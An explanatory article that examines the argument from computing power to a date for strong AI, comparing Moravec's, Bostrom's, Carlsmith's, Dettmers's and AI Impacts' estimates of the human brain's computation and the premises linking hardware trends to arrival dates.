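# Will strong AI arrive before 2030? The arguments and the compute estimates behind them

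## What is the argument from computing power to a date?

Strong AI means artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work of a capable human across most fields, such as debugging a program, drafting a contract, planning an experiment or learning an unfamiliar job. Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to predict its arrival mainly from hardware. They estimate how much computation the human brain performs, extrapolate past growth in computer speed to find the year when machines would match the brain, and take that year as a rough date for strong AI. Several of these estimates fall in the 2020s, and people who think strong AI could arrive before 2030 still use them, often alongside other evidence.

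Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. The forecasts do not depend on that thesis, because they concern only what a machine can do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec first wrote up the argument in 1974, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He then published an essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), followed by two books and a journal paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), the same year, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published his in 2005. Interest revived with the recent growth of machine learning. Carlsmith (2020) re-examined the brain estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the foundation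 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while his colleague Ajeya Cotra worked on the cost of training AI systems. Turchin (2021) applied the argument to the present decade in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer performing some number of operations per second, N, can do the work of the human brain.
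2. Computers will reach N by a year that forecasters can foresee from the trend in hardware.
3. The software will exist by that year or soon after.
4. Therefore strong AI will arrive around that year.

In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) summarized the argument as the claim that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. The conclusion follows from the three premises, but some of them have much stronger evidence than others.

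### Counting operations

N is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, an AI chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, so ten of them add up to a petaflop and ten thousand to an exaflop. An exaflop is three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, larger than a petaflop. Forecasters seldom try to be more precise than one order of magnitude. Even the speed of a known machine depends on which operations are counted. Turchin lists the American supercomputer Summit at 200 petaflops, and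 at 3 exaflops for the operations used in deep learning.

Older papers measure computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so a 100-MIPS computer carries out 10^8 instructions each second. Conversion into FLOP/s is rough because some instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, aren't arithmetic. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that opens with Hanson (1998), the reviewer Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures vary with the benchmark and the chip's design. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

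Under Premise 1, N is enough but not necessarily the minimum, since a cleverer program might do the same tasks with fewer operations. The premise does not require the brain to work like a computer. A machine also needs things other than speed, such as memory. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the memory to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

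### From a number to a year

Premise 2 rests on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Both statements are about density, not speed. Bostrom proposed using "Moore's law" to mean exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which is closer to what an AI forecaster needs. The doubling time makes a great difference, since over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by 32, every 18 months by about 100, and every year by about 1,000.

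If the brain's work takes N FLOP/s, today's machines run at C FLOP/s, and speed doubles every D years, machines will reach N in D × log2(N/C) years, where log2(N/C) is the number of doublings needed to get from C to N. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or about ten years if speed doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years.

This arithmetic explains why such uncertain brain estimates can still produce fairly definite dates. A tenfold error in N is only 3.3 doublings, which Bostrom calculated would move his date by three to five years. The dates become much less definite if growth is slower. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated from 2017 figures that the price of hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and at that rate the same error would move the date by as many years. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive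 power beyond about fifteen years. He thought forecasters would have to rely on physics for later dates, and physics can be used to work out what engineers could build but not when they will build it.

The date also depends on how much the hardware can cost before it is too expensive to use. Moravec saw no reason why anyone would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, and he suggested that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI Impacts compared the cost of the hardware with the cost of a human worker. At roughly $100 an hour, a machine that runs day and night for three years could cost $2.6 million and still break even. The two prices differ by a factor of 2,600, or about eleven doublings, so two forecasters could agree about the brain's computing power and Moore's law and still put the date more than a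 decade apart.

### The software premise

Decades of price data support premise 2, but the support for premise 3 has always been much weaker. In 1976 Moravec argued for it by analogy with flight. A designer with a weak engine has to get the whole aircraft right before it will fly, whereas a powerful engine will lift a crude design that the designer can learn from. More computing power would likewise let AI researchers run wasteful programs, compare them by experiment and improve the better ones.

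Moravec's doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was not persuaded. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, wrote that the ideas of the day might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. If McCarthy was right, the hardware date would be a poor guide to when strong AI arrives, since it could come long after the hardware for lack of ideas or could have come long before with good enough programs. He granted, however, that the shortest path to AI might well include the increase in power that Moravec wanted.

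The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in 1998. Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Trends in chess and vision are weak evidence about those problems. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under the conditions of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

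Moravec added a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each have a standard workstation, full AI needs a machine a million times as powerful, and the cost of computing halves every year. The researchers succeed in year 20. If the funders dismiss all but ten of them and spend the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. His doubt implies that software takes a certain amount of human work however fast the machines are. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without an estimate of how many trials the work would take and how fast a given number of researchers could make them, which neither man had.

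Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience, as programs that learn by the same principles as the brain. He estimated that the necessary discoveries would take about fifteen years, but called this figure "a wild guess".

The disagreement continued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an essay against brain-based forecasts. Carl Shulman, defending the emphasis on hardware, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few, so hardware accounted for more of the change. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a research force of constant size still keeps improving its algorithms. Another commenter, Gwern, read Moravec as making a weaker claim than premise 3. On that reading, Moravec's hardware dates mark when cheap hardware lets serious research start, and strong AI follows after some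 unstated delay.

### Running a system and training it

Engineers produce the software for a modern neural network by training it, not by writing out its behaviour line by line. They run the network on a great many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total computation this takes, and running compute is what the finished system uses while it works. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a chip that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, classifying the picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second and training the network would take about 28 hours.

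The brain estimates in premise 1 are for the computing speed needed to run a brain-equivalent program. A computer that fast could still be far too slow to train one in any reasonable time. In 1998 Moravec already expected training and running to happen on different computers, and he saw this as an advantage that robots would have over animals. A factory supercomputer, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would do the learning once, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot it sold.

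Because of this separation, strong AI may need much more hardware than the brain figure suggests. But training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so forecasters can replace part of the guesswork in premise 3 with an estimate of training compute.

### What has to arrive

Forecasts are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. "Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are both close to strong AI, though some authors require a machine to match people at every intellectual task and others at most of them. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the most capable people in almost every domain, including scientific invention, judgement and social skills. He expected it soon after human-level AI. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial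 revolution did. A system might do this despite large gaps in its abilities, while a very capable system might not if few people used it.

Turchin estimates the arrival date of "Dangerous AI", which he defines as AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, either by acting independently or by helping people design weapons. Such a system could be much less capable than strong AI, so his date can be years earlier than another forecaster's date for strong AI, even when both expect the same rate of progress.

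A single term can also cover abilities that arrive at different dates. Open Philanthropy considered a definition of high-level machine intelligence that requires human performance at every skill in a set. By the time a system meets it, the system may be far better than people at most of those skills, so that progress seems to pass the milestone very quickly. Carlsmith worked with specific tasks, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour, or taking no more than a week to review a *Nature* submission as well as an average peer reviewer would. A machine might be able to do one of these tasks years before the other.

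### Possible, worth planning for, or likely

People who discuss whether strong AI will arrive before 2030 may be claiming that this is possible, that it is probable enough to plan for, or that it is more likely than not. A forecaster who gives strong AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045 thinks it possible before 2030, and may well think it worth planning for, but does not expect it by then.

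Turchin argues that Dangerous AI before 2030 is probable enough to plan for. He puts the chance at about 10 per cent, suggests elsewhere in the article that the threshold for concern is 5 per cent, and warns readers not to take his earliest date as a prediction. Readers have also thought Bostrom was claiming more than he was. He promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century in his abstract, but said in a 2008 postscript that one could also make a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50 per cent.

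A forecaster who relies on this argument alone needs confidence in all three premises together to move from "possible" to "more likely than not". Someone who gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, and each later premise 80 per cent if the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about 51 per cent. If the same person gives the software premise only 30 per cent, the result is 19 per cent. These are the odds that the argument succeeds. The probability of strong AI by the date in question could be higher, since strong AI might need far less computation than the brain.

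## How much computing power does the human brain have?

The brain does not perform floating-point operations, so nobody can benchmark it like a chip. Carlsmith compares estimating a sufficient computing speed to using a steel bridge to work out how many bricks a new bridge would need. An engineer can calculate how many bricks would replace the steel and be confident that number is enough, but cannot tell the minimum from the steel bridge.

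Carlsmith groups the estimates by four methods. The mechanistic method estimates how many operations are needed to model the signals that pass between brain cells. The functional method takes the computing power used by an existing program that does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and the communication method starts from the amount of communication between cells.

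### Bostrom's multiplication

Most estimates begin with neurons, the cells that carry the brain's fast electrical signals. A neuron collects inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike releases chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of that push is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists treat them as the main record of what a brain has learned.

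Bostrom multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded the product to 10^17 operations per second. He counted each bit that crosses a synapse as one operation, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the background noise. A program would not need to repeat the same message thousands of times. If it could replace each group of 1,000 neurons with one efficient module, the requirement might drop to about 10^14, the value Moravec had obtained from the retina.

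Bostrom also considered whether the time steps in his calculation were too long. A rate of 100 signals a second corresponds to steps of 10 milliseconds, but whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. He judged that one-millisecond steps would be short enough for almost everything the brain does, with exceptions such as locating sounds with two ears. An unoptimized simulation would then need ten times as many operations. He kept his original figure because he suspected that his other estimates were too high.

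Other writers have multiplied synapses by firing rate in much the same way. Carlsmith's survey of the literature includes Ralph Merkle, who in 1989 took 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses a second and got 10^16, and Max Tegmark, who in 2017 took the same number of synapses at one spike a second and got 10^15. In 1996 Robert Freitas estimated 10^14 bits a second, then divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word to get roughly a teraflop, or 10^12. Estimates of this kind range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they share a method, and a flaw in that method would make them all wrong.

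### Carlsmith's mechanistic range

Carlsmith's own mechanistic estimate has the same structure, but he examined each input and gave it a range. Most counts of synapses lie between 10^14 and 10^15. He estimated the firing rate mainly from limits on the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, allows its neurons an average of about 0.16 spikes a second. Even when Lennie chose every parameter to minimize the estimated energy per spike, the average was only 0.94. At 1.8 spikes a second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body.

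Recordings from living brains often show faster firing, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent, and recordings can miss them. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Some of the experts he consulted used rates of up to 10, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

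Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The estimate also requires the number of FLOP per arriving spike. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is a single addition. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested this model to Carlsmith. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers, which are a quarter as long as standard 32-bit numbers, would be precise enough for it.

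Carlsmith's high-end figure is 100 FLOP. Of these, 40 come from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for the rise and fall of a synapse's electrical effect over about 20 milliseconds, and the other 60 are a margin for complications that a simple model misses. The calculation therefore gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Input | Bostrom | Carlsmith, low end | Carlsmith, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
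| Synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Bostrom's synapse count and his 5 operations per signal are both within Carlsmith's ranges. Bostrom and Carlsmith differ on the firing rate, which Bostrom puts at 100 signals a second, 100 to 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith's estimate. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom would have calculated between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Both give 10^17 as their upper figure, but this is a coincidence, because Bostrom assumed very frequent signals that take few operations to process, and Carlsmith assumed rare signals that take many.

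A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not it fires. The simple rule used in many artificial neural networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, requires about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. Across 10^11 neurons, the total again ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the Hodgkin-Huxley equations more detailed than necessary.

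An estimate of the brain's computing power must also include learning, because the brain learns new tasks. A common family of learning rules changes a synapse based on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run one. Some biological changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so a program could use many operations on each such change without adding much to the total. Carlsmith concluded that learning would fit within the same range, though nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses.

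He left out several other kinds of signal, including hormone-like chemicals that drift through the tissue, direct electrical contacts between cells, and the activity of glia, non-neuronal cells about as numerous as neurons. Some of these clearly affect behaviour, but he doubted they would add much to the total, because each is slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes. A glial cell, for example, uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, according to one estimate.

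Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and then checked which more elaborate models would fit if he allowed 10 or 100 times as much, so the matching ranges for synapses, firing and learning are not independent evidence.

### Could the range be too low?

This range depends heavily on counting synaptic computation only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and anything more elaborate adds to that. Carlsmith regards updates without a spike as an engineering inefficiency rather than a requirement of the brain's work. If he is wrong, the range rises by orders of magnitude.

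Dendrites are another source of uncertainty. The simplest models treat them as wires that deliver inputs to the cell body, but real dendrites can produce their own spikes and combine inputs non-linearly, so that two signals together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

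Carlsmith calculated that the deep network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He took this as a sign that neurons might be more complicated than his range allows, but did not give it much weight because it was a single new result and the researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. The difficulty of predicting a system also doesn't show how much useful computation it performs. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane couldn't be used to run the supercomputer's programs.

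The structure of dendrites is another reason to expect that modeling them takes little extra compute. Suppose a simple model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies one non-linear step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendrites, each of which adds up 100 of them and applies its own non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there cannot be more of these steps than there are inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the original estimate counts computation only when spikes arrive. If a program has to recalculate every dendrite at every time step, even when few spikes are arriving, a few hundred dendritic steps per neuron could multiply that estimate by a hundred or more.

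### The case for at least 10^21

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s. This is among the highest estimates in Carlsmith's survey, but Dettmers meant it as a minimum. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial network widely used to recognize images, and left out learning, glia and the activity of genes and proteins inside the cell. If 10^21 is a minimum, forecasts that start from 10^15 are too early by about twenty doublings of hardware performance.

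The number is so large because Dettmers multiplied the synapses on a neuron by the branches of its dendrites. He gave a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, about 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches. That makes a billion pairs, each needing at least one operation at every time step. A program that instead processes each synapse and each branch once has 110,000 items to handle, about 9,000 times fewer.

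Adding is the better model of a tree because most synapses are far from any given branch and can affect it only through the combined voltage that reaches it from the rest of the cell. A program can sum the inputs on each branch and pass the totals along, without pairing synapses with distant branches. Dettmers also combined the last five time steps of the synapses with the last five of the branches, making 25 combinations, but a program could instead summarize the past in a few running values. It could also skip most synapses, because they have received no spike in the last few tenths of a second. These corrections lower his figure by more than four orders of magnitude and bring it inside Carlsmith's range. They do not show that the range is right, but they remove the reason for treating 10^21 as a minimum.

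Dettmers's reliance on the cerebellum is also questionable. He assigned nearly all of the brain's computation to it. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. If energy use is even a rough guide to where the brain does its processing, the cerebellum's share is far smaller than he supposed. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and doctors have reported that some of them have only mild intellectual difficulties, though others are more severely affected and researchers dispute the mildest cases.

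His remaining argument concerns the biology he left out. Proteins and genes inside a neuron respond to its activity, and he argued that they could add further orders of magnitude of computation. He also argued that evolution would have removed waste from an organ that uses so much energy, so engineers should not expect to match it with much less computation. But evolution faced constraints that engineers do not. Carlsmith's (2020) shorter summary of his own work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, lists limits on the brain's volume, its energy supply, the size of the genome that builds it, and the speed and reliability of its cells. Evolution also could not scrap the design and start again.

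### Could the range be too high?

Counting low-level parts can also overstate how much computation a machine performs. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The real figure is 10^14, about 200,000 times less. Programmers face the same problem when they simulate old chips. One team simulated a 1-megahertz processor transistor by transistor on a computer running at about 1 gigahertz, and the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed.

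It is unknown whether neurons and synapses resemble transistors in this respect, but some evidence suggests that they do. In a local network of thousands of neurons, the recorded activity follows only about ten independent variables, as if large groups of cells were jointly representing a few quantities. Part of this redundancy may exist to overcome noise, which digital computers do not have. A program that tracked those quantities directly might need far less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wrote that, with more time, he would have investigated this possibility first.

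He finds the arguments for smaller budgets stronger than the arguments that larger ones are necessary. He also admits the comparison is uneven, because it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that less would not be enough.

### The energy limit

Physics provides a ceiling that does not require a model of the neuron. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, concerns operations that destroy information, such as resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. Erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature T must release at least

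kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by 3 × 10^-21 gives just under 7 × 10^21, so the brain can erase no more than that many bits each second. Anders Sandberg published a similar calculation in 2016 and got about 2 × 10^22, having used a smaller value for the energy per bit.

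To convert erased bits to FLOP/s, a forecaster has to assume that a computer could reproduce the brain's processing with at most about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That assumption gives an upper limit of several times 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed.

Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, and the conversion is an obvious weak point. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for reversible operations, which lose no information. A physical process may also use almost no energy in the brain and still take a digital computer many operations to imitate, as could happen with chemical reactions among large numbers of molecules. He is therefore confident in the ceiling partly for other reasons. He found some related arguments persuasive, not all of which depend on Landauer's principle. Several of the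 experts he spoke to were quite sure of these arguments, though others were not, and the other methods mostly give lower numbers.

The brain probably operates far below the limit. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and neurons use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit they process. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. This overlaps with the mechanistic range, but the overlap deserves little weight because bits are not FLOP. The estimate still suggests that 10^21 leaves a wide margin.

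### Counting communication

Large computers often spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, and the same may be true of the brain, which devotes much of its tissue and energy to connections. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) presented an AI Impacts estimate of the brain's communication performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This unit comes from a supercomputer benchmark in which the machine builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and then searches through it. The score is the number of edges the machine follows each second.

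AI Impacts treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. It assumed 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the best supercomputer on the TEPS benchmark in 2015, scored 2.3 × 10^13, so by this measure the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful. Grace described the estimate as hazy in many ways. One weakness is that nobody had measured how often synapses carry spikes, so AI Impacts used the rate at which neurons fire.

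AI Impacts then converted TEPS into FLOP/s. The few computers it examined achieved about 1.7 billion TEPS per teraFLOP/s, or nearly 600 FLOP available for each edge traversed. At that ratio, its TEPS estimate for the brain corresponds to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate is higher than most of the mechanistic range, even though the two methods start from nearly the same count of spikes at synapses. Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, while the conversion from TEPS implies nearly 600. His multiplier comes from models of what a synapse does. The larger one comes from the balance of arithmetic and communication in a handful of supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same balance in the brain. The figure in TEPS is more useful than the conversion, because a machine could have enough FLOP/s and still move data too slowly. Carlsmith thought the method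 could prove informative but did not check its estimates.

### Simulating the brain in more detail

Copying a brain takes much more computation than only matching what it can do. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements at several levels of detail for whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to behave like a particular brain. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a model of individual spiking neurons about 10^18. Tracking the chemistry of metabolism would take 10^25, and protein complexes 10^27. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, the most detailed level, would take 10^43.

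In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most attendees expected the necessary level to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and Carlsmith also found the estimates very rough. The method Sandberg and Bostrom used elsewhere in their chart would give 10^19 FLOP/s for spiking neurons, not 10^18 (10^15 components × 10 FLOP each × 1,000 steps a second).

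Simulation teams have produced similar figures. In a 2009 paper, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Dharmendra Modha, a co-author, gave a magazine a much lower figure of 4 × 10^16 operations a second for a computer comparable to the brain. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to build detailed simulations of brain tissue, estimated 10^18 for a very detailed model of the human brain, and later about 4 × 10^29 for a real-time simulation of its molecules. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^19 for a simulation that would preserve someone's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse.

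Several of these figures, including 10^43 operations a second, are far above the energy ceiling of about 7 × 10^21, so the brain does not perform that many on its 20 watts. A simulation at that level of detail would use nearly all its computing power to calculate the movements of molecules, most of which may make no difference to what a person thinks or does. The high figures matter for strong AI only if nobody can find a simpler description that preserves the brain's abilities.

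Neuroscientists have not shown that they can identify the level of detail a simulation needs, even for very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, although computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed some structure but did not explain how the chip processed information. Forecasters who choose a level of detail for the human brain are therefore relying on a judgement that nobody can yet test.

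| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Mechanistic | 10^17 | Each synapse carries 100 signals a second and nothing is redundant |
| Carlsmith | Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | Each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, at 1 to 100 FLOP each |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Mechanistic | 10^19 | Each signal takes 1,000 calculations |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Mechanistic | At least 10^21 | Every synapse interacts with every dendritic branch of its neuron |
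| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up | Mechanistic | 2 × 10^21 | Every neuron needs its own seven-layer network |
| Landauer's principle | Limit | About 7 × 10^21 at most | One FLOP is enough for each bit the brain erases |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | The brain balances arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | Emulation | 10^18 | Individual neurons and their spikes are detail enough |
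| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | Emulation | 10^25 | The simulation must track the cell's chemistry |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | Emulation | 10^43 | The simulation must track random molecular events |

### Carlsmith's conclusion and its limits

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s (one petaflop) could match the human brain's performance with the right software, though he warns that such software may be very hard to write or train. He thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These figures are personal degrees of belief, not statistical results. Someone could accept both and still think it 40 per cent likely that a petaflop is too little.

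The figures cover arithmetic only. Carlsmith assumed that the computer would have enough memory, and could move data in and out of it fast enough, to keep its processors busy. Real machines often fall short, so a computer that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s could still be unable to run a brain-equivalent program at full speed.

Memory may be a tighter constraint than Bostrom expected. He assumed about one byte per synapse, or 500 terabytes, and noted that computers had historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A machine fast enough for his 10^17 operations per second would therefore have more than enough memory. But his argument depended on each synapse carrying 100 signals a second. At Carlsmith's lower firing rates, and with one FLOP per signal, a program would need one to ten bytes of memory for each FLOP/s. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes he needed,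 which is twenty times Bostrom's figure.

The choice of experts is another reason for caution. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, spoke to people who were willing to discuss the question, and often found them through other interviewees or through professional and social connections. He warns that this may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. The experts also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started with simple models that had worked in a few cases and wanted evidence that anything more was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving any of it out. Because so little is known about what most brain circuits do, an expert's starting point could determine whether the estimate was closer to 10^15 or 10^21.

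## Could efficient programs match the brain with less hardware?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power are based on the number of operations needed to reproduce the signals that pass between its cells. An engineer who only wants to match the brain's abilities can leave many of those signals out. For example, a program can replace a group of cells that finds the edges in an image if it finds the same edges, even by a different method. Replacing the brain's way of doing a task with a program that needs fewer operations is called algorithmic compression. Such savings seem possible because many neurons appear to repeat each other's work, perhaps to overcome noise that a digital chip does not have.

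Simulating a neuron in detail can take far more computation than doing its share of the brain's work. When a writer on a mailing list cited Hans Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to emulate a brain, Leitl (1998) replied in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumans* that a good PC of the time, with a peak of about 10^9 operations a second, could not run even one anatomically correct neuron in real time. Moravec allowed each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, a millionth of that PC's peak, because he did not intend to simulate neurons.

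### The retina calculation

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is simple by the brain's standards, and it is easy to study because it lies at the edge of the nervous system. A human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. One kind, the ganglion cells, sends about a million fibres to the brain through the optic nerve, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images of a million points each every second.

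Robot vision programs do similar work, and they need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplying by that factor gives 10^14 instructions per second. Synapse counts and firing rates play no part in the calculation. The 100 instructions are for a general-purpose computer, which Moravec thought might use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialized for one task.

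Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions a second comes to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

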